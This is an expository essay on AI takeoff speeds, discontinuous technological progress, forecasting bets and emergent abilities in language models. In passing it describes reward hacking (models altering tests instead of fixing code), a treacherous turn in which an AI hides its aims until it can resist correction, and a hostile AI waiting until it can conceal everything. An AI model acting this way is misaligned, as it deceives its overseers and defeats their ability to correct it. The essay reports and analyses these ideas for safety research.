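To illustrate the first premise, Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. They could hardly have done anything useful, and founding an academic field to try would have been absurd. He accepted that engineers analyse failures that have never happened, for example in nuclear power stations. But they work from a detailed design, so they can ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts. He didn't think anyone could do the same with an abstract description of a future AI.

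He did want some people to keep watch. He thought ten to 100 people could think about the general problem, and that society might set up a tracking system to tell everyone else when to begin. He worried that too many early warnings would lead people to ignore later ones. For example, enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for 50 years, and he expected people to ignore them when it really came.

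The value of early research depends heavily on the probability of foom, and just as heavily on the stakes. Suppose a project is worth 100 units if foom happens and one unit if it doesn't. If foom has a 50% chance, the project is worth 50.5 units on average, and if the chance is 1%, it is worth about two. A sensible funder might pay for it in the first case and not in the second. But if the project is worth 10,000 units when foom happens, because it might prevent human extinction, it is worth about 101 even at a 1% chance. Hanson agreed that extreme outcomes deserve some extra attention, but he doubted that AI was much more likely than other big changes to destroy what people value.

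### Is progress lumpy enough to surprise people?

Hanson's fifth premise is about how "lumpy" progress is. He gave an example in which human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year, which he granted would be high enough to justify doing something now. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it will take 200 years, give or take 10%, and nobody needs to worry about it arriving next year.

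The cases in between can be worked out too. Suppose AI needs a certain number of breakthroughs, one after another, each equally likely to come in any year. The average total wait is 200 years in every row of this table.

| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait for each | Chance that all come within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 14% |
| 2 | 100 years | 3.7% |
| 5 | 40 years | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20 years | 0.0004% |

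So if the average is right, Hanson needs to assume only moderately smooth progress to conclude that an early surprise is very unlikely. But the figures assume that people know the pace, and even quite smooth progress can arrive early if they have misjudged it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that breakthroughs take an average of three years each instead of 20. The chance of getting all ten within 30 years is then over 5%, more than 10,000 times as high as before.

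Hanson estimated the pace of AI progress by asking experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years, because people who look closely at a problem notice obstacles that others overlook. He concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He acknowledged that this kind of projection works only while the field's tools, people and incentives stay roughly the same. They soon changed, and the forecast now looks far too distant.

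Hanson's evidence that progress comes in small pieces was better, though indirect. In every academic field, the most cited papers account for only a small share of all citations, and the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. He conceded that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a rather large piece of progress, but thought it no bigger than earlier ones in computing. Citations are a doubtful measure, since they show how many researchers mention an idea, not how much it improves a machine. Hanson said he would change his mind if someone showed that a better architecture could make a system ten or 100 times as good, rather than 10% better.

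### Would the owners notice?

The sixth premise could fail even if the fifth is true. Hanson's example was an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to where passengers were waiting, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He thought larger failures would resemble coups, in which managers or generals stop obeying the people they work for, and that one firm's loss of control would not usually threaten the others. This is less reassuring if many firms use copies of the same AI, because a flaw hidden in one copy is hidden in all of them, and competition between the firms won't reveal it.

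Hanson restated his case in early 2023, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes it at length. He now expected the transition to much faster growth to take about a decade, which he thought was "plenty of time" for ordinary software testing to notice if an AI's behaviour didn't match its owners' aims. That makes his *W* about ten years. But the lead time includes solving a problem as well as noticing it.

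In the comments, Hanson made the good point that his critics could not use an AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners had failed to notice it becoming superintelligent. One commenter offered an explanation that didn't depend on superintelligence, which was that developers had no good measure of the abilities that would make a model dangerous and no mechanism to halt training when a model acquired them. That was a reasonable description of the industry at the time. Developers can build such measures, but someone has to do that work before the dangerous model exists.

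A treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, would be an even bigger problem for Hanson's view. He expected AI to fail often and on a small scale, as cars do, so that people could learn from each failure. An AI that made a treacherous turn would give them no small failures to learn from. In 2022 there was little evidence about how likely this was, and Hanson observed only that no existing system seemed inclined to mount a coup.

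### Deciding which work to do early

The philosopher Toby Ord made part of Hanson's argument several years before Hanson made it in this form. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) called the problem "nearsightedness". The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like or what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may later find that it was the wrong one, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. At that rate, saving four years of research in the 2040 example above would take more than 40 years of early work.

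But Ord did not conclude that people should wait, because some kinds of work are worth more if done early. Finding out early which problems matter most stops people from spending decades on the wrong ones. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Persuading others to join is also worth doing early, since an hour spent on it might eventually produce a hundred hours of work by other people. Nearsightedness also matters less for skills, money and influence, because they can be used for whatever turns out to be needed.

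Hanson thought AI was still too far away to justify building up a field. He said it is reasonable to do that shortly before people need it, but crazy to do it ten or a thousand times too early. Ord was working with much shorter forecasts. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. So Ord and Hanson could largely agree about method and still disagree about what to do, because Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years and Hanson for at least a century.

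Ord also considered whether some research has to happen in a fixed order, as each storey of a skyscraper has to be finished before the next is started. If a safeguard takes five such stages of two years each, it will take ten years, and neither extra people nor money saved for later can shorten that. Ord was less sure how important this was, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

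He later added an argument from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific work straight away, as a hedge against AI arriving early. Suppose researchers will have done 10,000 years of work in total if the danger comes late but only 100 if it comes early, and that the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to that total. An extra year now is then worth 100 times as much in the early case. Even if the early case has only a 10% chance, it accounts for about 92% of the expected value of that year's work.

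### What became of the early research

The safety research of those years is a partial test of how well early work carries over. The clearest success is a method for learning from human preferences, which Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks whose goals nobody could state precisely. A person watches two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate program learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices. If one clip scores two points more than another, the predicted chance that the person will pick it is about 88%. The AI system learns to behave in ways that get high scores, while the person keeps comparing new clips.

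The researchers tested this on video games and simulated robots. A few years later, OpenAI used the same basic method on a very different kind of system, training language models to follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, also depended on this method.

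This counts against the strongest version of Hanson's first premise, but less than it might seem. The method came from experiments on working programs, as he recommended, and companies were using it about five years later, a much shorter gap than the one between the year 1000 and nuclear weapons. It also improved their products, so they would probably have developed something similar without any interest in safety. And it rewards whatever people approve of, which may not be what is true or safe.

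*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is better evidence that people can describe a problem before the systems that will have it exist. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists it among the field's landmarks. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. The paper calls this "reward hacking", a term developers now use for language models that alter the tests for their code instead of fixing the code. The same problem can arise in any system that learns by maximising a reward, so describing it didn't depend on guessing the right design. Developers have not solved the problem, which is much harder than describing it.

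Russell's own research programme has had less practical influence. His 2021 lecture *The Future of AI* summarised several years of work on machines that are uncertain about what people want. One result concerns a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the person allows only good plans, the expected value is 6. So the robot has a reason to leave its off-switch alone. It loses that reason if it is already certain that the plan is good, or if the person often chooses badly. Companies adopted the general idea of learning from human judgements, but they did not rebuild AI on this foundation as Russell had hoped.

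The clearest example of early work that people largely abandoned comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and handle uncertainty about mathematics, without assuming any particular design for AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) includes new write-ups on the doomsday argument, a statistical argument about how long humanity will last, and on the smoking lesion, a decision-theory puzzle. Companies used little of this work in the systems they later built. In 2020 MIRI reported that another line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and by 2024 it had moved its main effort to policy and public communication.

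That fits Hanson's view that research without a concrete system to study tends to go nowhere. But MIRI said it made the change because AI was advancing too quickly for its kind of research to succeed in time. If MIRI was right, the work needed more time than people had allowed for, and should have started earlier or with many more people.

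## 2018 to 2023: how often progress jumps, and what a gradual takeoff looks like

Hanson had tied the value of early work to the chance of a sudden, runaway jump. Between 2018 and 2023, several researchers tried to work out how likely jumps are and how much time people would have if none came. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, addressed both questions in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He thought gradual progress was more likely than a jump, but he expected even a gradual takeoff to last only a few years and warned that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared.

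### A "slow" takeoff in six years

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the periods could overlap, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles is itself part of a four-year period in which it doubles.

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Here are two invented paths from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling:

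| Year | Growth in a slow takeoff | Growth in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 9% | 3% |
| 4 | 16% | 3% |
| 5 | 28% | 3% |
| 6 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

On the slow path, output grows about 2.4-fold from year 3 to year 6, so the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. On the fast path, it grows by only 20% over the same years. But even the slow path goes from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling in six years. Suppose people wait for the 9% growth of year 3, which would be a record for the world economy, and then need five years to prepare a safeguard. They finish at the end of year 8, a year too late. So accepting Christiano's view of takeoff gives no particular reason to accept Hanson's advice to wait.

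The word "slow" causes confusion about dates too. Christiano pointed out that, for any given date of superintelligence, a slow takeoff means AI changes the world earlier, because weaker systems will already have had large effects. Yudkowsky objected that the date isn't fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the large effects they predict may come later too. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead, since people hear "slow" as a forecast of longer timelines.

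### Would a slightly worse AI matter?

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a somewhat worse one that would have almost as large an effect. He concludes that AI will already have transformed the world by the time the extremely powerful one arrives.

The argument relies on competition. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it. Christiano used the same reasoning to argue that developers will already be using an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds one that is great at it.

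He accepted that nuclear weapons were a large exception to this pattern, and said he would be fairly convinced of a fast takeoff if the arguments for one were as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons had to be a jump. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage, in a chat log that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later published with a conversation between them. Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse system always comes first, but objected to the inference that a system almost as good has almost as large an effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost could. The Wright brothers' prototypes didn't really fly, let alone fly 80% as well as the final aeroplane. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency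 with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and seen it reach 10% of Bitcoin's transactions.

He also described a threshold much like Bostrom's treacherous turn. A hostile AI has good reason to do nothing while it can hide only 95% of what it does, but has reason to act once it can hide everything, so a small gain in concealment completely changes its behaviour.

The Bitcoin example is weaker than it looks because Christiano's claim is about whole industries. A single product can easily appear without warning while its industry grows steadily, and Yudkowsky conceded that industries sometimes make money before their greatest achievement. The concealment example is harder for Christiano to answer, because competition between companies does not make that kind of jump more gradual. But it requires an AI that already has hostile goals and understands its situation well enough to wait.

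Yudkowsky's other main objection was to measuring takeoff by economic output. He said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that regulators and bureaucracies accounted for the rest of the delay. He expected AI to run into the same obstacles, so that growth would stay at about 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore them killed everyone. His objection exposes a flaw in Christiano's definition. If AI improved smoothly but the law kept it out of most industries, the definition would class the takeoff as fast. It also means that economic statistics could be a very poor warning sign, and that people would do better to measure what AI systems can do.

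### Looking for jumps in other technologies

If Christiano is right about competition, large jumps should be rare where many people are trying hard to improve something. AI Impacts had been collecting cases since 2015, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarised what the group found in 38 trends.

The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps rather than choosing trends at random. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the progress before each new record, and calculated how many years early the record had come.

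Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show how the calculation works on real data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* tracks the highest temperature at which any known material does this. By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin (35 degrees above absolute zero), and it had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvin. At the old rate, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so the discontinuity was about 140 years.

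After that the record rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate 58 kelvin is only about ten years of progress.

Grace counted ten events that clearly put some measure more than 100 years ahead of its trend. Another five were clear jumps of ten to 100 years. In 48 further cases the new record was at least ten years ahead of the best-fitting trend, but the earlier data were so sparse or erratic that this wasn't very surprising. These are some of the clearest large jumps:

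| Event | Measure | Change | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Over a week to a few hours | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner | 351 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About twice that of TNT to 4,500 times | About 7,000 years |
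| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 14 hours to 24 minutes, between Moscow and New York | About 500 years |

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, only six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, the crossing would not have counted as a discontinuity. But aeroplanes took another 16 years to reach the range of about 1,600 miles that the crossing required. By then they were far faster than ships, so all those years of improvement showed up in the transatlantic speed record at once.

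People could have seen some of these jumps coming. Grace notes that a ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean, because it is unpowered for most of the journey. Someone who followed the steady improvement in rockets could have predicted that weapons would cross the Atlantic much faster as soon as a rocket had the range. A jump doesn't have to mean a short warning time if people know which underlying quantity to watch.

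Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the measure used and the trend it is compared with. Nuclear weapons were a 7,000-year jump in power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear jump in power per dollar. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. The SS Great Eastern, a very large steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

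Some of this supports Christiano. Jumps were much more common in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Counting the less certain jumps, the 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 each and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Many of these features weren't the main thing people wanted from the product. But the atomic bomb is a reason not to take too much comfort from this, because it let a single aeroplane destroy a city even though it wasn't cheap per ton of TNT equivalent.

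### From a base rate to AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump of more than 100 years. The researchers went looking for jumps, so this figure doesn't measure how likely a typical technology is to jump. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people asked for examples name 15 of those 20 and 25 of the smooth ones. Then 38% of the sample will have jumped, compared with 2% of all trends. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound, though it adds that it studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

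Even with a perfect sample, people would have to decide which rate to apply to AI. Clear large jumps came at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a single measure of AI has about a 2% chance of jumping in the next 20 years. If someone follows 50 independent measures, the chance that at least one jumps over the same period is about 63%. A headline about a sudden leap on some test is therefore much less surprising than a leap on a test that people picked beforehand.

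Large jumps also accounted for about 14% of all the progress in these trends. This figure is probably better than a yearly rate for judging whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human level, in a jump, because AI may cover an unusually large part of its development in the next 20 years. Google DeepMind later used the AI Impacts base rate in a safety plan that relies on gradual progress.

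Neither figure is the probability of foom, because the study is about how often technology departs from its trend and contains very little about inventions that can improve themselves. The 1987 superconductor was a 140-year jump, and most people's lives went on as before. Only two of the study's trends were about AI. Besides the smooth chess ratings, the group looked at image recognition. They found no jump of even ten years when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won a major contest in 2012, but their data went back only two years before that.

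Grace also noticed that jumps tended to come with lasting changes in the speed of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds for AI, people may not have a quiet period after a jump in which to catch up.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

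Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to turn their disagreement into a bet. They disagreed most about the last few years before superintelligence, when it would be too late for winning a bet to matter much. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling in four years and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model until after the main danger had arrived.

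They did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the best school-age mathematicians from each country have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano first thought this was well over five years away, but he raised his estimate to 8% after looking at some past problems and the scores needed for a medal. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky thought the chance of a gold medal was at least 16%.

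*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) is unusually useful because it sets out beforehand what each outcome would show. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI did, that person should trust Christiano only about a tenth more than Yudkowsky, since they had given that outcome 92% and 84%. A commenter thought the factor of two was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds less.

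Christiano said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he said it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had worked on automatic theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extend. These two positions are a little hard to reconcile, because a result that is little evidence about continuity shouldn't change anyone's estimate of a sudden takeoff by 20 percentage points.

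In July 2025 models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI's model got the same score, and Willison quotes the company's announcement that three former medallists marked each proof. OpenAI had not officially entered the contest (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025), but Christiano accepted that he had lost.

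The result surprised others besides Christiano. A prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45% at one point before the 2025 contest. Christiano wrote on the market's page that public progress in AI mathematics since the bet had been close to the fastest tenth of what he had expected. He had also imagined a fairly traditional theorem-proving program winning gold by solving the easier kinds of problem in a lucky year. The 2025 winners were instead language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

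Whether this was a jump depends on the measure. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, a silver medal, so the gain was seven points, or one more problem. On other measures the change was bigger. The 2024 systems needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language, then two to three days of computing. The 2025 model read the original problems and kept to the contest's time limit. AI Impacts could not have measured the size of any of these changes, because its method requires at least two earlier data points and Google DeepMind had one.

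People also disagreed about what the medals meant for AI in general. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) treats the use of general-purpose models as the important part, since the same techniques might bring large gains in other kinds of reasoning. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest happened to be a poor test because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a slightly harder fifth problem, the same models could have missed gold, and Christiano would have won the bet.

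Christiano had allowed for something like this outcome, writing that if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would change his mind in the same direction but by less. So the bet is decent evidence that he had underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but weak evidence about sudden takeoff, especially since Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal was unlikely.

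### Davidson's model of a three-year takeoff

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how long a gradual takeoff would last. His model measures the time from when AI could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. The model counts what AI could readily do, whether or not employers have adopted it, so much of Yudkowsky's objection about regulators and bureaucracy doesn't apply.

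The central quantity is "effective compute", the amount of computing that goes into training a model, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing counts as much as twice as many chips. The model needs four main inputs:

- the effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every job
- how much less is enough for an AI that can do 20% of them
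- how quickly companies increase spending, and how quickly chips and algorithms improve
- how much additional progress comes from additional research

In the model, companies then train a larger AI that can do more jobs, including some of the work of designing chips and algorithms. That speeds up research, so the next AI has more effective compute than it otherwise would and can do still more of the research.

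Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do every job needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. In a simplified version of his model, suppose spending grows 2.5-fold a year, computing per dollar 1.6-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 2.5-fold. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, so crossing the gap takes four years. If AI's help with research raises the yearly increase to 30-fold in the second year and 100-fold in the third, the crossing takes less than three years.

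Davidson's full model produced a similar estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from the 20% point to the 100% point, and would be well beyond human level within another year. The review compares this to Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still dangerously steep.

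The three-year figure is the middle of a very wide range. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 10% chance that takeoff would last under three months, 25% that it would last under a year, and 80% that it would last under ten years. He called these numbers far from robust. They also depend on when takeoff is counted as starting. He expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do 20% of all jobs, it would already be doing more than 20% of the research. If takeoff is instead measured from 20% to 100% of AI research, the chance that it lasts under a year is about 10%. A company that tracks how much of its own research AI is doing should therefore get an earlier warning than a government that tracks jobs.

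The size of the gap matters a lot. At a tenfold increase each year, a 100-fold gap takes two years to cross and a million-fold gap takes six. Nobody has measured the gap, because nobody has yet built the AI at the far end of it. The total requirement also matters. Companies can multiply their spending quickly while training is cheap, but *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that this becomes difficult once they are already investing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Extra researchers, whether human or AI, also get in each other's way, so doubling their number doesn't double the speed of the work, which weakens the feedback.

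The model can't settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because it assumes that AI can steadily do more jobs as effective compute grows. It leaves out the possibility that one company finds a missing insight, or that an AI hides its abilities. But it does show that takeoff could be very short even if Christiano is right about everything.

Davidson later concentrated on the feedback from software, which can run much faster than the rest because it doesn't require building factories. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimated how fast software would improve once AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The answer depends heavily on whether each improvement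 makes the next one easier or harder to find, which was also the unknown in the growth equation of the earlier debate. Ten years of progress arriving in a single new model would be close to what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity, but the same progress might involve no jump at all if developers released a slightly better model every week.

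## 2022 to 2026: sudden new skills in language models, and whether they could be foreseen

Davidson's model assumes steady progress, but Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, had reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that many individual skills don't improve steadily. They collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and much larger ones scored well. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous skills arrive this way, testing today's models gives little warning about the next ones.

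### Skills that only large models had

Wei and colleagues plotted scores on each task against the amount of computing that went into training each model. The computing axis was logarithmic, so equal distances along it stood for equal multiples. In most of the tests, the model saw a few worked examples and then a new question. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. In arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero while training compute grew by several factors of ten, and then they rose sharply. Here are some of the points at which skills appeared, with model size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

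| Skill | Model family | Training compute (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
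| Judging a word's meaning in context (WiC) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

When GPT-3 failed the word-meaning test in the last row, its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed a different kind of network. Google's PaLM, a larger model of much the same design, then passed the test. So even GPT-3's developers couldn't tell whether it needed a new design or just more computing power.

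The size at which models gained a given skill also changed. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters could do 14 tasks that older models with more than twice as many parameters could not, perhaps because it had better training data. A rule that requires safety tests only above a certain size could therefore miss a skill that smaller models have since gained.

A jump on these graphs may represent years of progress. On the exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, and the ones that did well used 30 to 50 times as many. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, crossing that gap takes two and a half to three years. With so few models in between, fairly gradual improvement could look like a cliff.

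### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created many of the jumps. Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and mistakes in different steps are independent. The chance of getting the whole task right is then *p*ᴸ. For a task with ten steps:

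| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting the whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% |

The model improves gradually from row to row, but a test that gives no credit for partial success shows it going from almost useless to fairly reliable. A small test exaggerates the change further. With only 20 problems, the model in the first row has a 56% chance of scoring zero, which would make it look unable to do the task.

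Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a smooth improvement. When they kept the original scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the target text exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest.

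The researchers could also produce jumps deliberately. Networks that compress and reconstruct images improve smoothly as they grow, but when the researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, describes the same effect, in which a cutoff turns smooth progress into "an apparent cliff".

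Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and found that small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose among options. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some of the reported jumps were products of the analysis, but did not claim that real jumps were impossible.

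### Most users need the whole task done

A payroll program that gets nine out of ten steps right may still fail to pay anyone, and someone breaking into a computer network has to get through every stage. For tasks like these, the jump in the last column of the table is real, even though the underlying improvement is gradual. This is a threshold effect, like the one in computer chess.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), similarly argues that people often ultimately care about the all-or-nothing measure, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict it from the smooth one. Researchers may also find the right smooth measure only after a jump, once they know what to look for.

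So the scoring argument is more useful as advice about measurement than as reassurance. Someone who tracks the success rate per step and knows how many steps a task has can foresee the change. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time finishes a 100-step task only 13% of the time, while one that succeeds 99.8% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, though, and a model that notices and corrects its own errors will do better than this calculation predicts.

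Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and no wrong answer more than 25%, so it gets the question right. A better-informed model could give the right answer 40% and still get the question wrong because it gives one wrong answer 45%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this shifting of probability among wrong answers as a reason forecasts of test scores are much worse than forecasts of a model's overall error.

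### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

Later studies found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next word in ordinary text. On two multiple-choice exams, scores began to improve only after loss fell below a certain value. The probability that models gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, showed the same turning point.

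A smooth average can also hide jumps in individual models. Developers can train the same model several times with different random seeds, which set the numbers it starts from. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learning addition fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, even under continuous scoring. If 10% of runs succeed at one size, 40% at the next and 80% at the one after, the average rises fairly steadily, even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. A company that trains its largest model only once can't tell whether the result is typical for that size.

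In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed such jumps in copies of small language models saved during training. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. One test was whether a model could continue a sequence it had already seen once. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the skill, but all the models at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it sooner on average.

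The researchers traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it uses. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump into the model from just before it, most of the skill appeared at once. The earlier model already had much of what it needed and lacked only one part. Yudkowsky had described something similar on a far larger scale when he argued that a single missing insight might hold back AI research.

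However, these experiments are weak evidence about a cliff in AI as a whole. The tasks were tiny, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2026 model, has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. A skill like programming probably draws on many smaller skills, and if each appears suddenly but at a different time, overall programming ability can still improve smoothly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that before calling a skill emergent, researchers should show that the skill is new, that the model isn't relying on memorised text, and that simpler models lack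 the skill. In its view, nobody had conclusively done so.

### Predicting a skill before it appears

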